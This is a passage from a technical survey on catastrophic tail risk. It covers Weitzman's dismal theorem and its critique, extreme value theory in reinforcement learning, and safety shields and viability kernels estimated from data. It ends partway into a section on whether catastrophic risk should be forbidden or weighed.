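Weitzman argued that infinite expectations of this kind threaten the cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Let C be future consumption after climate damage, relative to consumption today, and let η measure aversion to risk. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), so it becomes extremely valuable as C approaches zero. Apart from a discount factor, the amount that people would give up now for one guaranteed unit in the future is

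E[ C^(−η) ] = E[ e^(−ηY) ], where Y = ln C.

If Y is normal with a known mean m and standard deviation s, the expectation of e^(−ηY) is exp(−ηm + η²s²/2), which is finite. But if s must be inferred from n observations, averaging over its plausible values gives Y a Student's t distribution, which has power-law tails. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially while the probability density shrinks only as a power of |Y|, so the expectation is infinite for every positive η. More observations increase the exponent of the power law, but the tails still follow a power law for any finite n.

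The result is so strong because the tail index of 1/C is effectively zero. The power law applies to the logarithm of consumption, so the probability that 1/C exceeds x falls only as a power of ln x, which is slower than any power of x. No positive moment of 1/C is therefore finite.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman limits how bad an outcome can be, using a parameter that resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation or the natural world. The analysis then depends critically on that parameter, perhaps more than on the discount rate.

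Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, raises several objections. One is that the utility function is unrealistic near zero consumption, since it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10 to the power of minus a million. Another is that physical evidence can bound the uncertain quantity. Nordhaus infers from a 400,000-year ice-core record that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this argument and replied that the damage at very high temperatures is so uncertain that a bound on temperature hardly helps.

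Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If no policy can stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids do not affect the choice between policies, however large the expected loss. The operator of the leaky plant, by contrast, can change the probability of the loss.

In the empirical part of the reply, Nordhaus estimates the tail index of economic disasters. For falls in output of at least 15 per cent within a decade, across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, the estimate is 4.22, with a standard error of 0.16. For the 30 largest disasters over periods of 5 to 25 years, it is 2.31, with a standard error of 0.43. Nordhaus concludes that with an index of 3, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. The threshold should be 3, because this expectation is the moment of order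 η of 1/C, which is finite only if η is below the tail index. Nordhaus's condition uses the exponent of the density near zero, which is one lower than the index estimated from the data. With the estimate of 2.31, an η of 2.5 would make the expectation infinite, and Nordhaus's numerical illustrations use 2.5 and 3.5. The data are therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus suggests, though past falls in output are only an indirect guide to climate damage.

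Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and in a later restatement (2011) said he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technicalities. The basic idea still holds when losses are bounded, as the three-state example shows. If no failure can cause a loss greater than M, the mean loss is finite at every index, and the choice depends on M.

| Tail index | Value of M above which holding is better |
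|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 million |
| 1 | 196 billion |
| 1.05 | about 7 × 10²⁹ |

An operator who believes the tail index is 1 must decide whether a plant failure could cause a loss of more than 196 billion units, when normal output is 1 unit per step. At 1.05, the case for holding relies on losses too large to have physical meaning. Bounding the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the bound then mostly determines the answer.

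### Disturbances and the size of the margin

The kernel's indifference to L does not extend to disturbances. Suppose that a number x must stay between −m and m, and that

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + wₜ,

where u is the control and w is random noise, independent from step to step. If the controller can cancel the state by choosing u = −x, the next state is simply w. For noise that is symmetric with a single peak at zero, this is the safest choice, and the system fails when |w| exceeds the margin m.

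Any unbounded noise, whether Gaussian or heavy-tailed, leaves the exact kernel empty. If a designer assumes that |w| never exceeds 5 and sets m to at least 5, the kernel contains every permitted state. How reliable this kernel is depends on the noise's tail. Standard Gaussian noise exceeds the assumed bound about once in 1.7 million steps, while Student's t noise with 3 degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3, exceeds it about once in 65.

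Epsilon-viability takes the tail into account. For an exit probability of one in a million per step, the margin must be about 4.9 under standard Gaussian noise and about 130 under Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom. The t distribution's larger standard deviation, 1.73, explains only a small part of the gap, because rescaling it to 1 would still leave a margin of 75. A designer who knew the standard deviation but wrongly assumed Gaussian noise would choose a margin of about 8.5, and the system would exceed it about once in 290 steps instead of once in a million.

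Because the controller can cancel the state from anywhere, every permitted state has the same survival probability. The epsilon-kernel in this example is therefore either the whole interval or empty, depending on the tail of the noise.

A longer horizon requires a wider margin, since the largest of H disturbances must stay inside it. A whole-run tolerance of ε again allows an exit probability of about ε/H per step. With a power-law tail this means

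C m^(−α) ≈ ε/H, so m ≈ (CH/ε)^(1/α).

The Gaussian tail falls roughly as exp(−m²/2), which gives a margin of about √(2 ln(H/ε)). The table shows the exact margins for a tolerance of 1 per cent over the whole run.

| Horizon in steps | Gaussian | Student's t, index 3 | Student's t, index 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 28 | 6,300 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 130 | 630,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.7 | 600 | 63 million |

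Extending the horizon a hundredfold adds about 1 to the margin for Gaussian disturbances. For heavy-tailed disturbances, it multiplies the margin by 4.6 at a tail index of 3 and by 100 at a tail index of 1.

These patterns are cases of the Fisher–Tippett theorem, which *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents as background to its method. If the largest of n independent draws has a limiting distribution after suitable rescaling, that limit is of the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull type. Gaussian noise leads to the Gumbel type and power-law noise to the Fréchet type. The Weibull type arises only for quantities with an upper bound, and for these a finite margin can make the exact kernel non-empty.

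Better control helps less when the noise is heavy-tailed. Suppose the controller can remove only a tenth of the deviation x at each step, so the next state is 0.9x + w. Under Gaussian noise, deviations accumulate, and the margin needed to keep the chance of exit at one in a million per step rises from 4.9 to about 11. With a tail index of 3, the margin stays close to 130, because nearly every exit comes from one very large disturbance that no earlier action could have prevented. Engineers facing such noise gain more from widening the limits or shielding the system against the largest disturbances than from making the controller more responsive.

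Estimating the margin means extrapolating far beyond the data. Suppose a designer has about 6,500 recorded disturbances from the t distribution with index 3, of which about 100 exceed 5. Extending a power law with the correct index from 5 gives a margin of 124, close to the true 130. But an index estimated from 100 values has a standard error of about 0.3. An estimate two standard errors too high gives a margin of about 73, and one two standard errors too low gives about 278.

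### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with such extrapolation. Its main tool in reinforcement learning is the peaks-over-threshold method. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, use it to minimise the CVaR of a policy's total cost. The underlying theorem states that, for a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

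P(X − u ≤ y | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The tail is a power law with index 1/ξ if ξ is positive and exponential if ξ is zero. If ξ is negative, the excess is at most −σ/ξ.

The method fits ξ and σ to all losses above u and uses the fitted curve to estimate what lies further out. With s = P(X > u)/(1 − β) and ξ neither zero nor above 1, the estimate of CVaR is

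CVaR_β(X) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ].

For example, let 5 per cent of runs have losses above 10, with σ = 2. At β = 0.999, CVaR is about 27 if ξ is 0.2, about 63 if it is 0.5 and about 293 if it is 0.8. The choice of threshold also matters, because the generalised Pareto distribution may fit badly if the threshold is low, and a high threshold leaves few observations to fit it to.

Unlike a plain average, this method uses moderately large losses to help estimate the extreme ones. In one test, Davar and colleagues used 2,000 simulated losses per training step and β = 0.998, so a plain average relied on only four of them. Their method found the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as ξ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. In a test on hedging a financial option, it also had smaller errors than the plain average, especially with 1,000 simulated price paths instead of 10,000. Neither method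 converged to the exact optimum.

Their software discards any fit with ξ above 0.9 to keep the CVaR estimate from exploding, and uses the plain average if no fit is acceptable. This makes training more stable but rules out the most dangerous tails in advance. The Pareto loss in the three-state example has a mean of 1,000/(1 − ξ), which is 10,000 at the cut-off. With that mean, an operator who maximises expected return always reaches. The critical index of 1.052 corresponds to a ξ of 0.95, above the cut-off.

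The choice of estimator can impose a stricter limit. For the hedging test, Davar and colleagues estimated ξ from the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = (S² − Ȳ²) / (2S²).

This is always below one half, so the estimated tail index is always above 2, even if the true variance is infinite.

### Learning to control the tail of a run's cost

The cost of a run can have a heavy tail because the cost of a single step does. If independent step costs have a power-law tail, their sum over a fixed number of steps has the same tail index, and a run with a very high total cost usually contains one step with a very high cost. A run's total can also be high because many small violations occur together, as in the navigation and locomotion benchmarks below. In these benchmarks, each step has a bounded cost and each episode has a fixed maximum length, so the total cost is bounded. The experiments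 can show whether an algorithm controls its worst episodes, but not how it performs when costs have a power-law tail.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extend the method of Davar and colleagues to neural networks. The original method had to re-evaluate the policy after changing each parameter, which is impractical for a large network. The extension computes all the derivatives at once by automatic differentiation, keeping the threshold fixed during this step. It estimates ξ with the formula whose result cannot exceed one half.

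The main test was hedging a call option on an asset whose price occasionally jumped upwards. Two networks with the same architecture were trained on the same data to minimise the CVaR of the hedging loss at β = 0.999, one using the tail fit and the other a plain average. They were then compared on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths selected because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1 per cent.

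| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, plain average | Ordinary paths, tail fit | Extreme paths, plain average | Extreme paths, tail fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The tail fit reduced losses considerably on the extreme paths and hardly at all on the ordinary ones. The advantage on extreme paths persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. However, the two methods reached similar values of the CVaR they were trained to minimise, and the authors caution against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk. The paths with the largest payoffs need not have the largest hedging losses, so a policy can reduce losses on high-payoff paths without much change in the tail of its overall loss distribution.

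A designer can also put the tail into a constraint. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a safety allowance to the usual limit on expected cost:

expected cost + q ≤ d.

Here d is the budget, and q is a chosen quantile of a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to costs above the mean. As high-cost episodes become rarer during training, the algorithm reuses earlier ones to steady the fit. It also replays extreme costs and rewards more often. The fitting took about eight seconds of a 12-hour training run.

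Gao and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight simulated robot tasks with a budget of 25 and six random seeds. They scored each method by dividing its average return by the share of episodes that broke the budget plus a small constant, then rescaled the results so that the five methods' scores sum to about 1. Their algorithm scored highest on seven tasks. On a task in which the robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards, it scored 0.275, against 0.192 for the next best method. In several of the speed-limited tasks it led only narrowly, for example by 0.233 to 0.231.

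The paper describes the result as zero constraint violation, but the training curves compare average cost with the budget, and the theorem guarantees only that each updated policy's expected cost stays within that budget. The mean is also a low threshold for applying a theorem about extreme values. In practice, the allowance q tightens the limit on average cost when the observed tail is long, which is useful but weaker than limiting the cost of every run.

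Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst, which estimates CVaR at β = 0.9. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is within the budget, which is again 25. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten has a mean cost of 10 but a CVaR of 100.

None of five standard algorithms was tail-safe on any of the three navigation tasks tested. The CVaR ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, the mean also exceeded the budget, so these policies were unsafe even on average. The exception was the algorithm CPO, which had a mean of 19 and a CVaR of 139. It earned a return of only 2.9, while three less cautious algorithms earned about 25.

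The paper then tests four kinds of stricter constraint, including one that tracks the remaining budget in the state, as Sauté RL does, and one that uses a learned estimate of whether the robot can still avoid a violation. As the constraints tightened, returns fell towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130. Because the policies lost reward and were still dangerous, this suggests that the algorithms failed to learn cautious behaviour. It doesn't show whether the tasks allow such behaviour.

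Results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which a robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit. On one of them, a standard algorithm had a mean cost of 308 and a CVaR of 597, while the authors' method reduced both to zero. That method was tail-safe with every random seed on three of four locomotion tasks, but on none of four navigation tasks. A version that penalised only mean cost was also tail-safe with every seed on the two tasks where the authors tested it, so modelling the tail was not essential there.

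Tetteh and Fleming link the difference to how often a policy produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were frequent in locomotion tasks and rare or absent in navigation tasks. The evidence is limited because every task with a controllable tail was a locomotion task, and each CVaR estimate is based on ten episodes.

### Tail constraints compared with kernels

A limit on the CVaR of the cost takes into account how severe the bad outcomes are, whereas a kernel that forbids exceeding a budget of 25 treats a run that costs 26 the same as one that costs 600. CVaR also remains usable when the kernel is empty, provided that the mean loss is finite. An algorithm can estimate CVaR from completed runs without a model of the system. These advantages matter in hedging and in tasks where small violations are tolerable.

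But a method that learns from completed runs can control only the kinds of loss that appear in them. Suppose an evaluator tests the policy of always reaching in 100 runs of 100 steps each. The plant fails in about 1 per cent of such runs, so there is a 37 per cent chance that no failure occurs and the estimated CVaR is zero. Extreme value theory cannot help here, because it extrapolates from moderate losses to large ones and this plant has no moderate losses. It can extrapolate from hedging losses, which come in every size.

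A CVaR limit also covers only the length of the run. If failure has a loss of 1, choosing "reach" at every step for 100 steps has a CVaR of about 0.099 at β = 0.9. This policy would satisfy a limit of 0.1 in every such run, but the plant would still fail almost surely if it kept operating. The kernel excludes "reach" over any horizon and before anyone has seen a failure, provided the model includes the transitions to Exposed and Failed.

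When disturbances are heavy-tailed, an engineer can compute a viability kernel assuming that disturbances stay below some bound, then fit a generalised Pareto distribution to recorded disturbances to estimate how often they will exceed the bound. If the tail index is 3, doubling the bound makes exceedances about eight times rarer, but the larger bound may leave fewer states in the kernel, or none.

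## Kernels estimated from data or imperfect models

The kernels described so far are all computed from a given model. An operator who has only records of past operation must first infer which transitions are possible, and no finite record can determine this with certainty.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that an action has never led to failure in n independent trials. If its true failure probability were p, a record this clean would have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure probability that the record leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

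p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. Bounding the risk at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A 1 per cent tolerance over 10,000 steps requires a bound of one in a million per step, which takes about three million trials. With hourly steps, that is about 340 years for a single plant or four months for a fleet of 1,000 identical ones. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a record from new plants may not apply to old ones.

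The bound shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. Data alone can therefore support an epsilon-kernel but not an exact one, because an exact kernel requires some transitions to have probability exactly zero. *Robust Shielding* (Hamel-De le Court et al., 2026) makes the same point about confidence intervals, which always allow a positive probability for a transition that nobody has observed.

An operator can save effort by studying each transition separately. In the three-state example, "reach" leads to failure once in 10,000 times, so a tester who counts only failures needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A tester who records every transition needs only 3,000 uses of "reach" for the same chance of seeing the plant overheat, and 29 attempts at "retreat" for the same chance of seeing it fail. The recursion then combines the two findings. But this saving requires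 a simulator that can start in Exposed. On a real plant, 29 visits to Exposed would take about 29,000 uses of "reach", and a failed "retreat" would destroy the plant.

### Assuming a minimum probability

Castellano and colleagues get around the problem by assuming that every transition is either impossible or has probability at least μ. The chance of missing a possible transition in N samples is then at most (1 − μ)ᴺ, which is below e^(−μN). There are at most 2|S|²|A| combinations of state, action, next state and damage or no damage. Adding up the chances of missing each one shows that the samples reveal every possible transition, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each state-action pair has

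N ≥ (1/μ) ln( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

samples. For the three-state example, with four actions, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is about 7,300. The number of states matters little, because it appears inside the logarithm. A model with a thousand times as many states would need only about three times as many samples per pair.

The method only has to detect transitions, which is usually easier than estimating their probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 1/μ samples per pair, whereas finding a policy whose value is within ε of the best takes 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and μ = 0.001, detection needs about a thousand samples per pair and finding the policy needs about a million. When μ is one in a million, both need about a million, so detection takes fewer samples only when the dangerous transitions are fairly common.

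The data cannot confirm the value of μ. Suppose an engineer assumes μ = 0.001 for the leaky plant, where "hold" fails once in a million steps. A set of 7,300 samples of "hold" has a 99 per cent chance of containing no leak. The estimated kernel will then contain Home, although the true kernel is empty. The assumption excludes the very rare transitions that make up much of tail risk, so it needs support from physics or engineering. The method also needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones.

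A continuous system rarely visits the same state twice, so a different assumption has to connect observed states to unobserved ones. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the dynamics belong to a known space of functions. They learn a barrier function from data and use it to bound the probability of failure over a finite horizon. The "kernel" in their title is a measure of similarity between states, not a viability kernel.

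### Shields for a range of models

A robust MDP gives each state-action pair a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single distribution. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build these sets from samples by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition. The interval is based on the exact binomial distribution and contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ. With ψ transitions, all the intervals contain their true probabilities at once with confidence at least 1 − ψτ. The shield uses the risk allowances described earlier, but an adversary now picks the worst probabilities within the intervals. They prove that, with the same confidence, every policy the shield allows keeps the true failure probability within the tolerance.

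Suppose a tester of the original plant sees 10 overheatings in 10,000 uses of "reach" and 10 failures in 100 retreats, rates that happen to match the true probabilities. The 95 per cent intervals run from 0.0005 to 0.0018 for overheating and from 0.05 to 0.18 for a failed retreat. At the upper ends, about one "reach" in 3,100 leads to failure, instead of one in 10,000. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, a shield based on the point estimates would allow 100 uses of "reach", and a robust shield would allow about 31.

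This caution reduces the tester's output but protects against an unlucky sample. The chance of seeing five or fewer overheatings in 10,000 uses is about 7 per cent. A shield based on the observed rate of five in 10,000 would allow 200 uses of "reach" and double the intended risk.

If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the method again needs a minimum probability for any possible transition. The designer adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of all the successors seen so far. If the total exceeds one minus the minimum probability, the remaining probability is too small for another successor. With a minimum of 0.001 and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, "hold" passes this test after about 7,300 samples, the same number that the formula of Castellano and colleagues gives.

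The experiments tested the shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the program could construct them, and their rewards approached those of a shield with exact probabilities as the number of samples increased. Shields built from point estimates earned high rewards but often missed the required level at small and moderate sample sizes. With too few samples, as in one version of Pac-Man, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the tolerance.

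The theorem is stronger evidence of safety than these tests, because each safety estimate came from 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds. Even 15 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of 18 per cent.

### Learning behind a shield

The robust shield relies on a simulator for its samples. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that knows which transitions are possible but has to learn their probabilities while it operates. The agent starts with a cautious shield, and the program re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes.

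The shield allows an action if some policy can then keep the estimated failure probability over the next 100 steps at or below 5 per cent. If no action qualifies, it allows actions whose estimated failure probability is within one percentage point of the lowest. It does not track risks already taken, so it does not limit the risk of the whole run.

Only one of the paper's three estimators has a guarantee for finite data. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which works poorly for rare events because its intervals are as wide for them as for common ones. After 10 overheatings in 10,000 uses of "reach", the upper limit of a 95 per cent Hoeffding interval is about 0.015, eight times that of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The default estimator learns faster but has no such guarantee. All three converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every transition.

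The agent collects no data on actions that the shield blocks, so an action that looks dangerous only for lack of data may stay blocked forever. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and pick a random action on 5 per cent of steps. This helped it find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it also means the shield does not guarantee safety during training.

With the default settings, the final policies failed with probabilities of 0 to 4.5 per cent in four environments and 8.3 per cent in the fifth, which simulates an aircraft avoiding another plane. The second plane moves at random and its behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, so the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. According to the paper, the agent can also settle early on a mediocre route. Frequent visits narrow the intervals along this route, so it looks safer than unexplored alternatives,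 and a shield that assumes the worst keeps the agent on it even if an alternative is safer.

The number of steps the shield looks ahead mattered more than most other settings. The table shows its effect in two environments. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads, one safe and the other more rewarding but dangerous. In the gravity environment, it must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in.

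| Steps ahead | Crossroads, failure | Gravity, failure | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

The methods above estimate transition probabilities. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead assigns each state s a value V(s), and the viability kernel is the set of states where V(s) is at least zero. The designer first chooses a safety margin g(s), which is negative in the failure set and non-negative elsewhere. V(s) is then the lowest margin on the trajectory from s under the policy that keeps this minimum as high as possible.

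For the car approaching a wall, g is the distance to the wall, and V is the distance that would remain after full braking. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, V is 10 when the car is 50 metres away and −10 when it is 30 metres away.

The classic method solves a partial differential equation for V on a grid, so it is practical only in a few dimensions. To learn V from experience, an algorithm can use the recursion

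V(s) = min { g(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. This equation can have many solutions. If a safe state can only lead back to itself, the equation reduces to V = min { g, V }, which any number up to g satisfies. An algorithm that starts from the wrong number may never correct it. Many methods therefore add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

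This equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it, but the solution is no longer the lowest future margin. If a system is certain to fail in k steps, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 afterwards, its true value is −1 but its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is positive once k reaches 69, so the method classifies the state as safe even though failure is certain. Lowering the margin at failure to −25 raises this threshold to 325 steps but does not remove it.

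In a deterministic system, this kind of discounting can only enlarge the computed kernel. The term γ min { g, V } uses the smaller of the current margin g and the future value V, but (1 − γ) g adds part of the current margin however bad the future is. The error disappears as γ approaches 1, but learning becomes slower.

Other formulas preserve the sign of V but shrink its magnitude. Wang and Zhang point out that V is then so close to zero for distant failures that small errors in a neural network can flip its sign.

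Random transitions cause a different difficulty because a given state no longer leads to a single trajectory. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the probability that a policy ever enters the failure set instead of a yes-or-no answer. This gives an epsilon-kernel, whereas a method that keeps a single safety value may hide a small risk by averaging it with good outcomes.

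### Learning the sets directly

Wang and Zhang's Monotone Viability Learning avoids discounting by learning the sets of the exact recursion one after another from a fixed collection of recorded transitions. A neural network learns to recognise the states of K₁, where a transition counts as a success if it causes no violation and ends in K₀. Another network then learns K₂ using K₁, and so on. The labels are always 0 or 1, so they do not shrink as the horizon grows.

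Each network estimates the share of recorded actions that succeed from a state, and the method keeps the state if this share is at least 10 per cent. The threshold is low because one good action makes a state viable, however many bad ones the record contains. The method also keeps any state from which the record shows a long enough safe run.

If transitions are deterministic and the networks' errors stay below the threshold, provably no state outside the true kernel survives all rounds of the recursion. The learned set also includes every viable region where the recorded behaviour often enough chose actions that keep the system in that region. The proof relies on determinism because it guarantees that an action that succeeds once in a state always succeeds there.

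With random transitions, an action with a high success rate may still be dangerous. In the three-state example, "retreat" succeeds nine times in ten, so Exposed is far above the threshold and every round keeps it, making the learned kernel {Home, Exposed}. A separate check on individual actions requires an estimated success rate of 99 per cent. This blocks "retreat" but allows "reach", because both outcomes of "reach" lie in the learned kernel. Removing Exposed from the kernel would not block "reach", which would still succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

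The test case for the method was a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the dataset contained 200,000 transitions. The table compares the learned kernels with a grid computation at 60,000 test states, averaged over three random seeds. Overlap is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

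| Method | Overlap | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone Viability Learning | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR, discounted values | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| FVI, sign-preserving values, known dynamics | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

Accepting an unsafe state is the worse error for a shield, and the new method made it most often. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected many safe ones. Discounting alone would have had the opposite effect, so its caution probably comes from how it estimates the best action from recorded actions.

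The method then controlled simulated robots and cars in 17 tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode. It met the limit on every task, with an average cost of about 0.4 on the eight robot tasks and 0.3 on the nine driving tasks, lower than any of the six methods it was compared with. Its average rewards were competitive but not always the highest. Learning the kernel from only a quarter of the data made little difference on the three tasks tested.

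The limit still allows violations, and the average cost rounded to zero on only five of the 17 tasks. Each average covers 60 episodes, so even an average of exactly zero would be consistent with a true violation rate of one episode in 20. When an action fails the check, the method executes whichever of ten candidates has the lowest predicted cost, even if that candidate also fails the check.

### Learning safety together with reward

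*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines the two objectives in a single value. Its algorithm learns the safety value of the current policy and caps the expected reward at that value. If the designer scales up the safety margin enough, the cap does not affect sufficiently safe behaviour but makes leaving the kernel unattractive. The paper proves that, for finite models and under several conditions, the learned policy stays in the kernel and earns the highest reward possible there.

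One condition is that every non-viable action has a clearly negative safety value under some disturbance. The three-state example violates this condition if overheating happens by chance. With margins of 1 at Home and Exposed and −1 at Failed, the safety value of Exposed is 0.80, because the method averages the 10 per cent chance of failure with the 90 per cent chance of recovery. The safety value of "reach" is 0.9998, almost the same as that of "hold". If an adversary instead decides whether the plant overheats and whether "retreat" works, the value of "reach" falls to −0.96 and the example no longer violates the condition. A designer who wants this guarantee to cover rare accidents therefore has to model them as an adversary's choices.

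A neural-network version was tested on 11 simulated robot tasks with adversarial disturbances, using 1,500 runs per task. The average cost never exceeded 0.03 per run and rounded to zero on seven tasks. The method earned more reward than a separately trained safety filter on all but one task. The paper acknowledges that using neural networks voids the strict guarantee, and even 1,500 runs without a failure would only bound the failure probability at about 1 in 500.

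In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) focus on avoiding failures during training. Their algorithm trains several models of the dynamics on the same initial data and treats a prediction as uncertain where the models disagree. A safety filter then learns, entirely in simulation, to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. The kernel contains the states from which some policy can avoid both with high probability over a finite horizon. It starts small and grows as the filtered policy collects data from the real system.

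In tests on balancing a pole on a cart and on a walking robot with a 17-dimensional state, this approach reduced failures during training at least 100-fold compared with three other methods. On the cart task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. It earned at least as much reward as the other safe methods, but less than a version without a safety mechanism. On the walking task, its rewards stopped improving early, and the paper suggests that the method expands the known region less efficiently when there are many dimensions.

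Treating the unknown as unsafe makes the kernel too small at first, which is safer than making it too large. But comparing models reveals a gap in the data only if their predictions differ there. After 500 uses of "reach", there is a 61 per cent chance that the plant has never overheated, in which case every model would confidently predict a return to Home.

### Four kinds of model error

An estimated kernel can be wrong for several reasons, which call for different checks.

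| Error in the model | Effect on the estimated kernel | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A missing transition | Too large, or too many viable actions | The system makes a move that the model treats as impossible |
| A wrong nonzero probability | Exact kernel unchanged; epsilon-kernel too large if the model understates the risk, too small if it overstates it | Events are more or less frequent than predicted |
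| A coarse state description | Too small if the model includes every outcome of the merged states; too large if the data cover only the safer ones | The next state depends on earlier history |
| An incomplete failure set | Too large | Harm occurs in runs that the log counts as safe |

A single observation can reveal a missing transition, but some of these observations are more harmful than others. If the model of the three-state example omits overheating, the kernel still contains only Home, but "reach" appears viable. The first observation to contradict the model is then a visit to Exposed, which the plant survives nine times in ten. If the model instead omits the possibility that "retreat" fails, the kernel also includes Exposed, and the first observation to contradict the model is the loss of the plant. An operator should therefore record every unexpected transition and stop to correct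 the model after the first one, even if it did no harm.

Including an impossible transition in the estimated model makes the kernel too small. This error can persist indefinitely, because the shield blocks the action that would provide evidence that the transition cannot happen.

Wrong probabilities are easiest to notice in events that precede a failure. If the model predicts 10 overheatings in 10,000 uses of "reach", the chance of seeing 20 or more is about 0.3 per cent, so a count of 20 is strong evidence that the model understates the risk. Direct failures are much less informative, because even if the leaky plant leaked ten times as often as the model predicts, 10,000 steps would probably pass without a leak.

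A coarse state description can make the kernel too small or too large. Suppose that "retreat" always works in plants with sound pipes and always fails in plants with worn ones, and that a tenth of plants have worn pipes. In a model that ignores the pipes, "retreat" fails one time in ten, so the model rules out "reach" for every plant, including those that could safely recover from overheating. If all the data come from new plants with sound pipes, "retreat" always works in the model, so the model allows "reach" for every plant, and a plant with worn pipes fails the first time it overheats.

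A designer can look for such errors by checking whether history improves the predictions. If Exposed were a complete description, a plant that had already recovered five times would still have a 10 per cent chance of failing on its next "retreat". Here the chance is zero, so the state omits relevant information. A coarse description can also reduce performance without compromising safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows close to the best safe reward, but the proof assumes that each history in the coarse description corresponds to a single history of the real system.

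An incomplete failure set is the hardest error to find from data, because the model may still predict every transition correctly. If nobody has classified river pollution as a failure, a method that learns from recorded violations will label polluting transitions as safe, and more data will only increase its confidence in those labels. Evidence of the missing failures has to come from outside the model, such as from inspections, complaints or accident reports. The Hamilton–Jacobi methods also require the designer to supply a margin for every state. The paper on the unified operator lists this requirement as a limitation, since margins are often difficult to specify in unstructured environments, where the system may be unable to observe its full state.

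## Should catastrophic risk be forbidden or weighed?

Even with a sound model and a complete failure set, a designer has to decide whether to exclude risky actions or to put a price on them. The case for exclusion has four premises:

1. Failure is irreversible.
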